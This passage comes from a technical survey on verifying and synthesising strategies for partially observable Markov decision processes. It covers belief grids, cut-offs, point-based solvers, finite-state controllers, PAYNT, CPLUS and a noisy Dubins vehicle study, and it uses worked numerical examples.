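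The two lanes show how this works in numbers. Let a crash cost 1,000 and end the trip, and let the grid consist of the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 and 1 the vehicle knows which lane is free and crosses at a cost of 2. Let x be the value at 0.5. Looking from there leads to 0.9 or to its mirror image 0.1. Neither is in the grid, but 0.9 lies four-fifths of the way from 0.5 to 1, so its interpolated value is 0.2x + 0.8 × 2. The equation is

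x = 1 + 0.2x + 1.6

and its solution is 3.25. No strategy can cost less than that. The figure is far too optimistic, because the interpolation treats a vehicle with the belief 0.9 as if, with probability 0.8, someone told it which lane was free.

To get an upper bound, the program extracts a strategy. It follows the true beliefs from the start and at each one picks the action with the lowest cost according to the interpolated values. Under this strategy, the vehicle looks up to a lead of three and crosses at a lead of four. The program then computes the strategy's actual cost, 7.15, so the minimum lies between 3.25 and 7.15.

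| Beliefs in the grid | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 3.25 | 7.15 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | 4.64 | 7.15 |
| 0, 1 and the beliefs for leads of up to three | 7.11 | 7.11 |

The last grid has nine beliefs, two fewer than the second, but its bounds meet, so the position of the grid beliefs can matter more than their number. The matching bounds prove that crossing at a lead of three is the best of all strategies, not just of those that wait for a fixed lead.

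### The method in PRISM

Norman and colleagues automate this in four steps:

1. Convert the requirement into one about reaching a target, adding a step counter to the model if necessary.
2. Lay a regular grid over the beliefs and solve the equations on it by value iteration, interpolating wherever an action leads off the grid.
3. Extract a strategy, build the Markov chain that it produces and solve that chain.
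4. If the two bounds do not settle the question, increase the resolution and repeat the second and third steps.

A grid of resolution M contains every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/M. This regularity makes interpolation fast, but the grid grows quickly as M increases. If 20 states share an observation, resolution 2 gives 210 beliefs for them and resolution 10 gives about 20 million.

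Nobody can predict how large the gap between the bounds will be at a given resolution. A higher resolution may even make the bounds worse, because it can drop beliefs that a lower one included. Resolution 3, for example, omits the belief 0.5, which resolution 2 includes. Doubling the resolution avoids this because it keeps all the old beliefs.

Norman and colleagues also cite a proof that the approximation converges as the grid becomes finer, provided that rewards are non-negative and their total is finite. They extend this result to probabilities of reaching a target. The extension cannot hold for maximum probabilities in every POMDP, because upper bounds that always converged would make an undecidable problem decidable.

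### The maze and its correction

For the 11-location maze, a grid of 19 beliefs was enough to make both bounds equal the true minimum of 4.3 moves. The enlarged maze needed more work.

| Resolution | Beliefs in the grid | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4.3846 | infinite |
| 3 | 74 | 4.8718 | 5.3077 |
| 4 | 150 | 4.8846 | 5.3077 |
| 5 | 283 | 5.0708 | 5.3077 |
| 6 | 501 | 5.3077 | 5.3077 |

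The program had found its final strategy by resolution 3, and the other three refinements only proved that no strategy does better. A user who just wants a good strategy could have stopped early, but finding out whether 5 moves are achievable required resolution 5.

The answer of 5.3077 for the maze is wrong, even though the bounds met. Bork and colleagues report an error in the original model and give 5.69 for a corrected version, or 5.08 with full observability. PRISM's results agree with theirs on the corrected model.

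A count by hand confirms the new figure. The maze has a row of five locations with three dead-end corridors leading south from it, each three locations long, and the target is at the end of the middle one. The robot starts at one of the other 13 locations. With full sight, the shortest routes from these locations total 66 moves, an average of 5.08. Without full sight, a robot that sees walls to the east and west goes north until the view changes. This wastes two moves from one location in the middle corridor and four from the other. Two locations in the top row also look the same, and guessing between them wastes another two moves from one of them. The total is then 74 moves, an average of 5.69. When the lower and upper bounds meet, they rule out errors in the approximation, but the model itself could still be wrong.

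### Exploring only the beliefs that arise

A regular grid covers many beliefs that the agent will never have. The method that Bork and colleagues added to Storm in 2020 builds the grid as it explores, starting from the initial belief and following each action. When an action leads to a belief outside the grid, the method replaces it with the surrounding grid beliefs, weighted as in the interpolation, and continues from those. The result is a finite MDP, which Storm solves with optimistic value iteration.

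The program can also stop at a belief and insert an upper bound there. For each state in the belief, it computes the highest probability of success for an agent that sees everything, then averages these probabilities over the belief. This is an upper bound because an agent with less information cannot do better. The bound is useful where seeing the state would make little difference. It is useless in the two-lane example, where a vehicle that sees everything always succeeds, so the bound is 1.

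Storm then refines the model repeatedly. It doubles the resolution for observations whose beliefs lie far from their grid neighbours. It explores further where the upper and lower bounds are far apart, as long as a nearly optimal strategy would lead there. Every round produces a valid bound, so the user can stop at any time.

Two of the test models resemble a vehicle moving among hazards. In Drone, the agent must reach a target while avoiding an obstacle that moves at random and is visible only within a limited radius. In Refuel, the agent cannot see its own position, its movements are uncertain, and it must avoid fixed obstacles and recharge on the way. For a version of Drone with 1,226 states, Storm found an upper bound of 0.98 in less than a second and one of 0.97 in 194 seconds. PRISM had no answer after an hour at the coarser of two resolutions, and it ran out of its 32 GB of memory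 at the finer one. For a version of Refuel with 208 states, Storm's loop found the exact value, 0.67, within a minute. The value would be 0.98 if the agent could observe everything, so most of the risk of failure in this model comes from the agent not knowing where it is.

Bork and colleagues attribute the improvement over PRISM mainly to building the model on the fly, along with better engineering. Most of the remaining time goes into tracking beliefs and finding their neighbours, and comparatively little into solving the resulting MDP.

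The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a model is to solve. Storm solved a rock-collecting task with 6,553 states exactly within a minute. The analysis of a version of Refuel with 470 states ran out of memory after narrowing the answer only to between 0.45 and 0.58. A model of a robot on a small grid had only 17 states, but it took about two million beliefs to get an upper bound of 0.94, when the lower bound was 0.93.

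### Cut-offs and clipping

Interpolation cannot give a lower bound on a maximum probability, because the chords lie above the curve. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) presents two other ways to stop exploring and still get a valid lower bound.

They explain both with a three-state POMDP, which one can picture as a vehicle at a blind exit. The road is blocked in one state and clear in another, and the vehicle cannot tell these two apart. The third state is the end of the trip. The vehicle can wait or go. The road starts blocked, each wait clears a blocked road with probability 0.5, and a clear road stays clear. Going ends the trip and earns a reward of 1 only if the road is clear. A vehicle that waits n times and then goes succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^n, so the supremum is 1, but no strategy attains it. The belief MDP is an infinite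 chain in which the probability of a blocked road is 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

A **cut-off** ends the exploration at some belief and inserts the value of a simple strategy from there. Suppose the program stops after two waits, when the road is blocked with probability 1/4. If the vehicle then goes at once, it succeeds with probability 0.75. If it instead tosses a fair coin at every step to decide between going and waiting, it is certain to succeed from a clear road. From a blocked one, its probability of success y satisfies

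y = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 × y + 0.5 × 1)

which gives y = 1/3. The cut-off value is 0.25 × 1/3 + 0.75, or about 0.83. Both figures are valid lower bounds, because the vehicle really could behave in either way, and the program can use whichever is higher. Storm bases its simple strategy on the best actions of an agent with full sight. The bound also improves if the program explores further before it stops. After ten waits, going at once succeeds with probability 1,023/1,024.

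**Clipping** instead replaces a belief with one that the program will explore anyway. At the same belief as before, the road is blocked with probability 1/4. The program removes this 1/4 and rescales the rest, which leaves the belief that the road is certainly clear. In the finite model, the vehicle moves to that belief with probability 3/4, and with probability 1/4 the trip ends with a reward of 0, the worst outcome possible from a blocked road. The bound is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. In larger models, the program solves an optimisation problem to choose, from a finite set of candidate beliefs, the one that requires removing the least probability.

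Clipping is meant for beliefs that gradually approach a limit, like those in the example, where a cut-off depends heavily on how good the simple strategy is. It is less suitable for expected costs because the worst outcome from a state is often an infinite cost, since a badly driven vehicle may never arrive. Removing any probability from such a state makes the bound infinite.

In the tests, cut-offs alone were fast and often close to the upper bound.

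| Model | States | Lower bound from cut-offs | Time | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 384 observations | 1,226 | 0.79 | under 1 s | 0.94 |
| Drone, 761 observations | 1,226 | 0.86 | under 1 s | 0.97 |
| Refuel, smaller version | 208 | 0.67 | under 1 s | 0.69 |
| Refuel, larger version | 470 | 0.45 | under 1 s | 0.51 |

The upper bounds come from the 2020 method. PRISM took 4,625 seconds to bound the value for the smaller Refuel model between 0.67 and 0.72, and exceeded the limits of two hours or 64 GB on the other three models. The gaps between the lower and upper bounds for Drone are wide, but the lower bound for the second version rose further when the program explored more beliefs.

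Clipping rarely improved the bounds enough to justify the extra computing time. On a network model with about 200,000 states, cut-offs alone took 290 seconds to give a lower bound of 769 on the maximum reward, against an upper bound of 819. Adding clipping gave the same lower bound but took 6,640 seconds. One exception was the rock-collecting task with 6,553 states, where cut-offs alone proved only that a cost of 38 was achievable, while clipping with a fine enough set of candidates lowered this to 20, the true minimum. Bork and colleagues still conclude that clipping does not generally improve on cut-offs.

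### Storing plans instead of values

Planners in artificial intelligence use a different method, called point-based value iteration. It stores a set of plans, each with a list of numbers called an alpha-vector, which gives the plan's value from each starting state. A plan's value at a belief is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability the belief assigns to each state. The set's value at that belief is the value of its best plan there.

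In the two-lane example, "cross on the left" succeeds with probability 0 if the left lane is blocked and 1 if the right lane is blocked. These probabilities are reversed for "cross on the right". "Look until one reading leads by two, then cross" succeeds with probability 0.988 in either case. If the agent assigns probability b to the left lane being blocked, choosing the best of the three plans guarantees a success probability equal to the largest of 1 − b, b and 0.988.

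To improve the collection of plans at a given belief, the program tries each first action. For every observation that may follow, it picks the stored plan that is best at the resulting belief. It then joins the best first action and its follow-up plans into a new plan, which it stores. Because the new plan has a value in every state, it often improves the bound at many other beliefs. The program does this only at selected beliefs, which avoids the exponential growth of a regular grid.

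SARSOP, one of the most scalable of these programs, selects beliefs by searching forward from the initial belief along the routes that a good strategy would take. It also keeps an upper bound and stops when the gap between the bounds at the initial belief is small enough. In *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) adapted SARSOP to temporal logic. They combine the POMDP with an automaton for the formula, give a reward of 1 for reaching a state in which the formula is sure to hold, and set the discount factor to 1, so that the expected reward is the probability of reaching such a state. On a grid world of nine cells, SARSOP reached a given precision much faster than PRISM's grid method. They then tried larger tasks.

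| Task | States | Lower bound | Gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit two places and avoid a third, 10 by 10 grid, noisy position | 101 | 0.904 | 0.0099 | 207 s |
| Drone reaching a region undetected, 5 by 5 grid | 626 | 0.94 | 0.008 | 78 s |
| Drone reaching a region undetected, 7 by 7 grid | 2,402 | 0.94 | 0.019 | 12,588 s |
| Rover collecting a good rock and no bad one, 7 by 7 grid | 12,545 | 0.979 | 0.0009 | 87 s |

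The computation for the larger drone task ran out of memory before it reached the desired precision, although the task has only a fifth as many states as the rover's. The drone sees the agent on the ground only when it is close, so most of the time its belief spreads over many positions, which change over time. The rover is uncertain only about which rocks are good or bad, and this stays fixed. For the first task, Bouton and colleagues also simulated 10,000 trips with the computed strategy, and about 90 per cent succeeded, in line with the lower bound.

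### What discounting did for the proofs

SARSOP is meant for discounted problems, and its convergence depends on the discount. Suppose again that the two-lane vehicle has a useless sensor, so its best option is to cross with a 0.5 probability of success. A program that starts from the full-sight bound has an upper bound of 1 at the belief 0.5 and never lowers it, because looking leads back to the same belief and so also counts as worth 1. With a discount of 0.95, looking would be worth 0.95 after the first update, 0.9025 after the second, and so on until it was worth less than crossing.

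Interval iteration can get stuck in the same way. Merging end components fixes this for ordinary MDPs, but the fix does not work for belief MDPs in general. PRISM's grid avoids this particular problem because its value iteration starts from 0 and stops at 0.5.

Each bound remains valid when the discount factor is 1 if it was valid at the start. The small gaps in the table are therefore meaningful, but the program was not guaranteed to reach them. Bouton and colleagues write that it could reach any precision with unlimited computing time, but no algorithm can do this for undiscounted probabilities of reaching a goal in every POMDP. Bork and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that the error bounds of point-based solvers need a discount factor or a limit on the number of steps. They name Goal-HSVI as a notable exception, which explores a tree of possible futures, cuts off branches using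 sound bounds, and relies on positive costs instead of a discount.

Planners that keep the discount can handle much larger models. *Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2025) replaces each list of numbers with a neural network that estimates a plan's value from the state, and applies the method to a rock-collecting task with over 400 million states. The networks' estimates are not bounds, but the strategy can run without the networks, as a table of actions and responses to observations. In principle, a model checker could then compute the strategy's true undiscounted probability of success, which would be a sound lower bound. With 400 million states, however, the resulting Markov chain would be very hard to solve.

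### Rewards that promise too much

No single moment completes an endless task such as GF depot, so a planner must reward some other event. Bouton and colleagues reward every state in any end component of the underlying MDP where an agent that sees the state could stay for ever and satisfy the formula.

Zhou and colleagues object that this can be too optimistic, because an agent that does not know its state may be unable to use the component. In their example, the agent can start with action A or action B. Action A leads to one of two states that look the same. The agent could complete the task from either if it knew which one it was in, but the action it needs in one leads to a dead end from the other. Action B also leads to one of two states that look the same, but repeating a single action succeeds from both. Rewarding all four states makes A and B appear equally good, although only B guarantees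 success. The objection doesn't affect the drone task in the table above, because that task is complete once the drone reaches its region.

They fix this by rewarding beliefs instead of states, using the lower bound they derive from belief supports. The reward for a belief depends on the probability it assigns to a **winning support**, a set of states from which one common strategy satisfies the formula almost surely. At the start of the two-lane example, a sound reward is therefore 0.5, while rewarding each state separately would give 1.

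The POMCP planner, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, chooses actions during the trip based on these rewards. Once the agent reaches a belief whose whole support is winning, it can switch to the strategy that the program has already verified. If the support is only partly covered, the agent can keep searching in the hope of a higher probability of success. Zhou and colleagues report that the method finds reliable strategies where earlier methods fail, and that it handles a range of LTL tasks on three standard benchmarks.

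The rewards give a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula but no upper bound, so a low value may mean that the task is nearly impossible or only that the program found no winning support. A vehicle that is always slightly unsure of its surroundings may never reach a belief that the method can fully certify, even when a strategy with a very high probability of success exists.

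## Giving the agent a fixed amount of memory

A strategy based on beliefs has to update the probability of every possible state after each observation. A **finite-state controller** stores much less. It has a finite set of memory states, a rule that picks an action based on the current memory state and observation, and a rule that picks the next memory state. Either rule may be randomized. A controller with a single memory state is a memoryless strategy.

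A controller leaves no choices open, so together with the POMDP it forms a finite Markov chain. Each state of the chain pairs a state of the POMDP with a memory state. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of one transition. The controller picks an action with probability 0.5, the action leads to the next state with probability 0.6, and the controller keeps its memory state with probability 0.5. The chain therefore makes this transition with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. A POMDP with 1,000 states and a controller with five memory states give a chain of at most 5,000 states, which a model checker can solve easily.

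The result is exact for this controller in this model, but, as with any single strategy, it bounds the best achievable value from only one side. A low probability may mean that the task is hard or that the controller is poor, and telling which requires a belief-based bound from the other side.

In the two-lane example, the vehicle sees its latest reading, so it needs memory only for earlier ones.

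| Controller | Memory states | Probability of safe arrival | Expected cost until the trip ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look once, then cross | 1 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Cross once two readings in a row agree | 2 | 0.979 | 4.30 |
| Cross once one reading leads by two | 3 | 0.988 | 4.44 |

The second row is an example of how to calculate these figures from the chain. Let a be the probability of a safe crossing when the latest reading is correct and the vehicle is still looking, and b the same probability when the latest reading is wrong. Then a = 0.9 + 0.1 × b and b = 0.9 × a, so a = 0.989 and b = 0.890. The first reading is correct with probability 0.9, so the overall probability of a safe crossing is 0.9 × a + 0.1 × b = 0.979.

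### Two locations that look alike

Kwiatkowska and colleagues show why memory helps with a version of their grid robot in which two locations look the same. A deterministic memoryless robot must go the same way at both, either east or south, and its probability of reaching the goal safely is 0. A robot with memory can do better by going east twice and then south, because each move east makes it more likely that the robot has reached the second location, where south is the right move.

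The following invented numbers show how much better a controller with memory can do. The robot starts at the first location. Moving east takes it to the second location with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it in place. At the second location, moving east has no effect. Moving south leads to the hazard from the first location and to the goal from the second. Going east twice and then south succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and going east three times and then south succeeds with probability 0.936. The controller has to count its moves, so it needs three memory states for two moves east and four for three.

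Chance can replace some of this memory. Suppose a memoryless robot goes east with probability q each time and south otherwise. At the second location it will eventually go south and succeed, so its probability of success x from the first location satisfies

x = q × (0.6 + 0.4 × x), which gives x = 0.6q / (1 − 0.4q)

For q = 0.9, x is 0.844, slightly better than counting to two. However, this robot makes ten moves on average instead of three. A robot that counts could use ten moves to go east nine times and then south, and would succeed with probability 0.9997.

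### Treating choices as unknown probabilities

The formula for x is an example of **parameter synthesis**, the search for values of the unknown probabilities in a Markov chain with which the chain meets a requirement. To find a controller, Junges and colleagues treat the probability of each of its choices as an unknown and use the same unknowns for states that look alike. The robot above therefore has one q for both locations. They prove that, for a fixed number of memory states, the possible values of the unknowns produce exactly the Markov chains that controllers of that size can produce. Programs written for parameter synthesis can then search for a controller.

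Memory can be added by making one copy of the model for each memory state and letting every action also choose which copy to enter. A memoryless strategy in the enlarged model is a controller with memory in the original.

The method can also find a range of controllers that meet the requirement. In the grid example, any q from 0.87 up to but not including 1 gives a success probability of at least 0.8. At q = 1, the robot never goes south and the probability drops to 0. Many programs avoid such jumps by keeping every unknown strictly between 0 and 1. Junges and colleagues prove that if some controller of a given size reaches the goal safely with probability above λ, so does one of the same size that gives every available action a positive probability. The restriction therefore never makes a requirement of this form impossible to meet.

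The number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of memory states, and even finding a memoryless strategy that meets a threshold is NP-hard. Still, Junges and colleagues report that a little memory was often enough in their tests, and that the method performed comparably to well-known POMDP solvers. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) gives an example in which adding memory roughly halves the average length of a run.

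### Searching through deterministic controllers

Randomised controllers are harder to test and explain, because the same situation can lead to different actions. There are only finitely many deterministic controllers of a fixed size to check, but *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) classes finding one that meets a requirement as NP-complete. The number of candidates grows very quickly with memory. If there are ten possible observations and four actions, and the next memory state depends on the current one and the observation, there are about a million candidates with one memory state, 10^18 with two and 10^32 with three.

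A program called PAYNT therefore evaluates whole sets of controllers at once. Where the controllers in a set differ, it lets the agent use any of their choices, even different ones in states that look the same to the agent, and solves the resulting MDP. The optimal value of this MDP is at least as good as the value of any controller in the set. If it is no better than the value of the best controller found so far, PAYNT discards the set. Otherwise, it may split the set and evaluate the parts in the same way.

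*Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) combines this search with Storm's exploration of beliefs, because each method can fail on tiny problems that the other solves easily. In one example, repeating a single action reaches the target in four steps on average, and PAYNT finds this strategy within a second. The problem has infinitely many beliefs, and Storm's result is still about 4.1 steps after it explores 1,000 of them. Another example has just nine beliefs, so Storm solves it immediately, but PAYNT has to consider about 20 billion controllers with three memory states. It finds the best of these on the 105th of 545 model-checking runs and uses the rest to prove that none of the others is better.

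In the combined method, Storm uses PAYNT's controllers instead of simple strategies where it stops exploring. PAYNT uses Storm's strategies to determine which actions to try first and where more memory is likely to help. In the second example, PAYNT now finds the best controller on the 23rd run. On a larger artificial problem with a 15-minute limit, the expected number of steps fell as follows.

| Method | Expected steps |
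|---|---|
| Storm alone | 18,870 |
| PAYNT alone, two memory states | 8,223 |
| Storm, using PAYNT's controller where it stops exploring | 6,471 |
| Both methods in a loop | 4,805, the optimum |

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed this problem to be hard for both methods. They report that value improved by up to 40 per cent across their wider set of benchmarks.

### Letting an opponent choose the hidden state

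A cautious way to find a memoryless strategy is to assume the worst about everything the agent cannot see. *Motion Planning under Partial Observability using Game-Based Abstraction* (Winterer, Junges and colleagues, 2017) does this by turning the POMDP into a game. The game merges all states with the same observation. The agent chooses an action, and an opponent then chooses which of the merged states the agent was in. The agent sees everything in this game, so a model checker for games can solve it. The opponent can always do at least as much harm as chance does in the POMDP, so the agent's probability of success in the game is a lower bound on the same strategy's probability of success in the POMDP.

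They tested this with a robot that crosses a room while a vacuum cleaner moves at random. The robot always knows its own position but sees the vacuum cleaner only when it is within three cells.

| Room | PRISM's POMDP method | Game | Upper bound with full sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 0.9882 in 176 s | 0.9740 in 0.6 s | 0.9882 |
| 5 by 6 | 0.9945 in 4,215 s | 0.9785 in 0.5 s | 0.9945 |
| 6 by 6 | out of memory | 0.9830 in 1.9 s | 0.9970 |
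| 30 by 30 | no model within the time limit | 0.9921 in 303 s | 0.9999 |

The game lowers guaranteed safety by one or two percentage points in the small rooms and is thousands of times faster in the second. In large rooms, the guarantee is close to the upper bound.

The guarantee is weaker in longer corridors, because the opponent can move an unseen vacuum cleaner to any hidden cell. The robot may pass it and then meet it again further on, which is impossible in reality. The guaranteed probability falls from 0.92 for a corridor of 40 cells to 0.83 for one of 100. Winterer and colleagues prevent such jumps by recording the regions where the vacuum cleaner could be, which gives the strategy some memory. The guaranteed probability is then 0.98 for every length they tested.

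Blind spots cause a similar loss. With two rooms joined by a doorway, the game guaranteed only 0.51, although a robot that could see everything could reach 0.9999. Adding two cameras near the doorway raised the guarantee to 0.998. A better strategy without the cameras may exist, so the 0.51 does not prove that they were necessary.

The method relies on hazards becoming visible when the robot gets near them. In the two-lane example, the opponent can wait until the vehicle picks a lane and then declare that lane blocked, so the best probability the game can guarantee is 0, however often the vehicle looks. Readings help there only by changing the probabilities of the hidden states, and the game does not include these probabilities.

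### Extracting a controller from a neural network

Recurrent neural networks can learn good strategies for large POMDPs, but their memory consists of continuous numbers, which makes their behaviour hard to verify. In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) therefore train a network, extract a finite-state controller from it and verify the controller. The training examples come from a strategy computed as if the agent could see the state. To extract the controller, they add a layer that rounds the network's memory to finitely many values, each of which becomes a memory state, and they record how these values change in simulated runs.

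If the controller fails verification, the model checker identifies the critical combinations of state and memory, and the program checks how random the controller's choices are there. If they are nearly random, the network has probably had too little training in those situations, so the program generates more examples starting from the critical states. If the choices are definite but wrong, the program gives the controller more memory.

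In the paper's small example, an agent starts in one of three states that look alike. Always going up reaches the target with probability 1/3, below the required 0.9. The wrong choices are not random, so the program adds memory. A controller with two memory states that goes up once and then down meets the requirement.

In a larger test, an agent has to cross a grid without hitting fixed obstacles or a moving obstacle that it can see only when nearby.

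| Grid | States | PRISM | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 333 | 0.84 in 74 s | 0.80 in 123 s |
| 5 by 5 | 2,725 | out of memory | 0.95 in 312 s |
| 10 by 10 | 49,060 | out of memory | 0.85 in 2,561 s |
| 30 by 30 | about 4 million | out of memory | 0.97 in 61,350 s |

For the largest grid, Carr and colleagues trained the network on examples from smaller ones. Each probability in the last column is the verified result for one controller. The grids where PRISM failed have no upper bounds, so the dip to 0.85 could reflect either a harder layout or a weaker controller.

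Verification took 2.2 of the 312 seconds on the 5 by 5 grid, while training took 206. In most of the benchmarks, allowing more than six to eight memory states barely improved the result. The guarantee applies only if the vehicle runs the extracted controller, because the network may act differently.

### Learning a controller from a planner's advice

Planners that simulate possible futures can suggest good actions in large POMDPs, but they give no guarantee before the trip and may respond too slowly during it. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, use such a planner as an adviser while they build a controller. Their method, CPLUS, adapts an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton by asking questions about it. It repeats four steps:

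1. Ask the planner which action it would take after various histories, and record the answers in a table.
2. Group histories that have led to the same advice in every continuation tried so far. Each group becomes a memory state of a candidate controller.
3. Compute the candidate's probability of staying safe with a model checker, and return the controller if this is above the threshold.
4. Otherwise, take a set of crashing runs that together are too probable, and find a point in them where the planner would have acted differently. Add this case to the table and start again, or give up if there is none.

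In their example, a robot on a grid four cells wide must stay safe forever with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. The first candidate always goes right, so it leaves the grid after four successful moves. The probability that the first four moves all succeed is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, which already exceeds the permitted 0.3 probability of becoming unsafe. The planner would have turned after three moves. The next candidate has four memory states, goes right three times and then moves up and down between safe cells. It reaches these cells as planned with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the model checker accepts it.

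Every controller that CPLUS returns meets the threshold in the model, even if the planner's advice was poor. The method is certain to finish only if the planner's advice amounts to a finite-state controller that meets the threshold with a small margin. Otherwise it may stop without returning a controller or run forever.

Chakraborty and colleagues also state that if any strategy stays safe for ever with probability above a threshold, some finite-state controller does too. Their proof assumes that a run that stays safe will almost surely reach a belief from which safety is certain. The earlier example from Bertrand and colleagues, in which the danger shrinks towards 0 but never disappears, contradicts this assumption. The theorem still holds, because after enough steps the danger is so small that the agent can ignore it and still keep the probability of staying safe above the threshold.

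In the experiments, each program had ten minutes per task. Storm computed the highest probability it could, and the other two looked for a controller above the threshold.

| Task and threshold | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid holes for ever, 20 by 20 grid, 0.5 | 0 of 5 grids | 4 of 5 grids | probability 0 |
| Go right 50 times, then down, 0.99 | 53 memory states, 139 s | none found | probability 1.00 |
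| Identify the duplicate in a deck of four cards, 0.5 | 356 memory states, 225 s | none found | probability 0.56 |
| The same with five cards, 0.5 | none found | none found | probability 0.51 |

For the second task, CPLUS used a limit of 100 steps because it cannot handle reaching a goal without a step limit. Storm failed on the grids because the strategies it used from the points where it stopped exploring did not keep the robot safe.

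CPLUS found large controllers that PAYNT could not, and it solved many grid tasks on which Storm failed. However, it did not solve any of the main benchmarks on which both other programs failed. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend it as one method among several. It can also make an existing strategy smaller. With Storm's strategy as the adviser for the four-card game, it produced a controller with 108 memory states, while Storm had explored 2,526 beliefs.

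### How much memory is enough

Finite-state controllers can come arbitrarily close to the highest probability of reaching a goal, but no program can compute, for every POMDP, how many memory states are needed to come within a given distance of it. Such a program would let us approximate the highest probability by checking every deterministic controller of that size, and approximating that probability is impossible in general.

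Adding memory until the results stop improving can end the search too early. Suppose a vehicle must pass 50 identical junctions and turn at the 51st, and it crashes if it turns too early. Every deterministic controller with up to 50 memory states always fails, but there is one with 51 states that always succeeds. A search that stopped after ten rounds without progress would never find it.

A search may also miss the best controller of a given size. Many methods improve a controller by small changes and can get stuck at a **local optimum**, where every small change makes it worse or has no effect. Suppose a crash in the two-lane example costs 1,000. A controller looks once with probability u before crossing. If it has looked, it follows the reading with probability v, and in all other cases it crosses on the right. Its expected cost is

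502 + u − 400 × u × v

With u = v = 0, the controller crosses on the right without looking, at a cost of 502. Looking more often helps only if the controller also follows the reading with probability above 1/400, and if it never looks, it has no reading to follow. A search by small steps can therefore stop at 502, although a controller that looks once and follows the reading has a cost of 103.

These objections matter most when a search fails, because the failure does not prove that the requirement is impossible to meet. If a search succeeds, the controller it finds meets the requirement, even if a better one exists. A belief-based bound can sometimes show that more memory would not help, as it did for crossing at a lead of three in the two-lane example.

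Small controllers are also easy to run and inspect. The vehicle looks up its next action and memory state in a table, which takes the same short time at every step, whereas a strategy based on beliefs requires arithmetic over many states. An engineer can read a controller with three memory states line by line and notice, for example, that the vehicle never looks again after a certain reading. This is hardly possible with 356 memory states, although a model checker can still verify the controller. Engineers can also design controllers to tolerate errors in the model's probabilities.

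## What studies of vehicles and robots found

The vehicles and robots in these studies all lack some information, such as their own position, the location of an object or what a person will do next. None of the studies solves a POMDP. They turn the hidden information into something the robot can see, or assume that it sees everything, so that they can use the faster methods for MDPs and games. They also represent continuous motion with a finite model. The oldest study proves that its result carries over to the continuous motion, but the studies that use grids do not prove this.

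### A vehicle that measures only its turning rate

A Dubins vehicle is a simplified model of a car or aircraft that moves forward at constant speed and cannot turn more tightly than a given radius. In *Probabilistically Safe Control of Noisy Dubins Vehicles*, Cizelj and Belta (2012) studied one with unreliable steering. It must enter a pick-up region and then a drop-off region without entering an unsafe one. The vehicle knows its exact starting position, as an indoor robot would when leaving its charging station. After that, it can measure only how fast it is turning, using a gyroscope.

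Cizelj and Belta divide time into stages of 1.2 units, and the vehicle chooses at the start of each stage whether to turn left, go straight or turn right. The steering adds a random error of up to about 6 per cent of the full turning rate, and this error stays constant during the stage. The gyroscope shows which third of the possible range the error lies in. Cizelj and Belta assume that all errors in the range are equally likely, so each reading has probability 1/3.

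The vehicle's position is hidden, but its past commands and readings are known, so Cizelj and Belta use this history as the state, which makes the model an MDP. This is feasible because the trip has only six stages. With three commands and three readings per stage, there are at most 9^6 = 531,441 full histories, and the models they built had about 20,000 states. Each model took about four minutes to build, and a tool based on PRISM then found the best strategy in about one minute.

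Each history allows many slightly different paths. The program follows one path with each error in the middle of its range, and computes two extreme paths, one with every error at the bottom of its range and one with every error at the top. It draws a disc around the position on the middle path, just large enough to reach the farther of the two extreme positions. A pick-up counts only if the whole disc is inside the region at some moment, and a run counts as unsafe if the disc touches an unsafe region. Every run that succeeds in the finite model therefore also succeeds in the continuous one. The probabilities of the readings are exact, so the finite model gives a proven lower bound on the vehicle's probability of success.

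For three layouts, the computed probabilities of success were 98.1, 87.4 and 89.2 per cent. In 10,000 simulated trips per layout, the vehicle succeeded in 100, 92.8 and 93.5 per cent of trips. The computed probabilities are lower because the discs are conservative. Cizelj and Belta left tests with a physical vehicle to future work.

The method suits only short trips because the discs grow quickly. A constant error in the turning rate causes a sideways error that grows with the square of the time. For a vehicle driving straight ahead, the disc has a radius of 0.014 after one stage and 0.52 after six, more than half the minimum turning radius. A drop-off region less than 1.04 units wide could not contain that disc, so the delivery would never count. A gyroscope twice as accurate would halve the radius but raise the maximum number of histories to 34 million.

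The formula in the study is weaker than the task. It is

Pmax=?[¬unsafe U (¬unsafe ∧ pickup ∧ P>0[¬unsafe U (¬unsafe ∧ dropoff)])]

By the usual rules of PCTL, the inner P>0 requires only that a safe delivery is still possible after the pick-up. A vehicle that always collected its load but delivered it one time in ten could score 1. A single P operator expresses the task correctly:

Pmax=?[¬unsafe U (pickup ∧ (¬unsafe U (dropoff ∧ ¬unsafe)))]

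In their proof, Cizelj and Belta treat the computed value as the probability of completing both parts. If the program implemented their formula as written, the bound would not cover the delivery. In the simulations, the success rate was above the computed value in all three layouts, which gives some reassurance.

### An aircraft with a human operator

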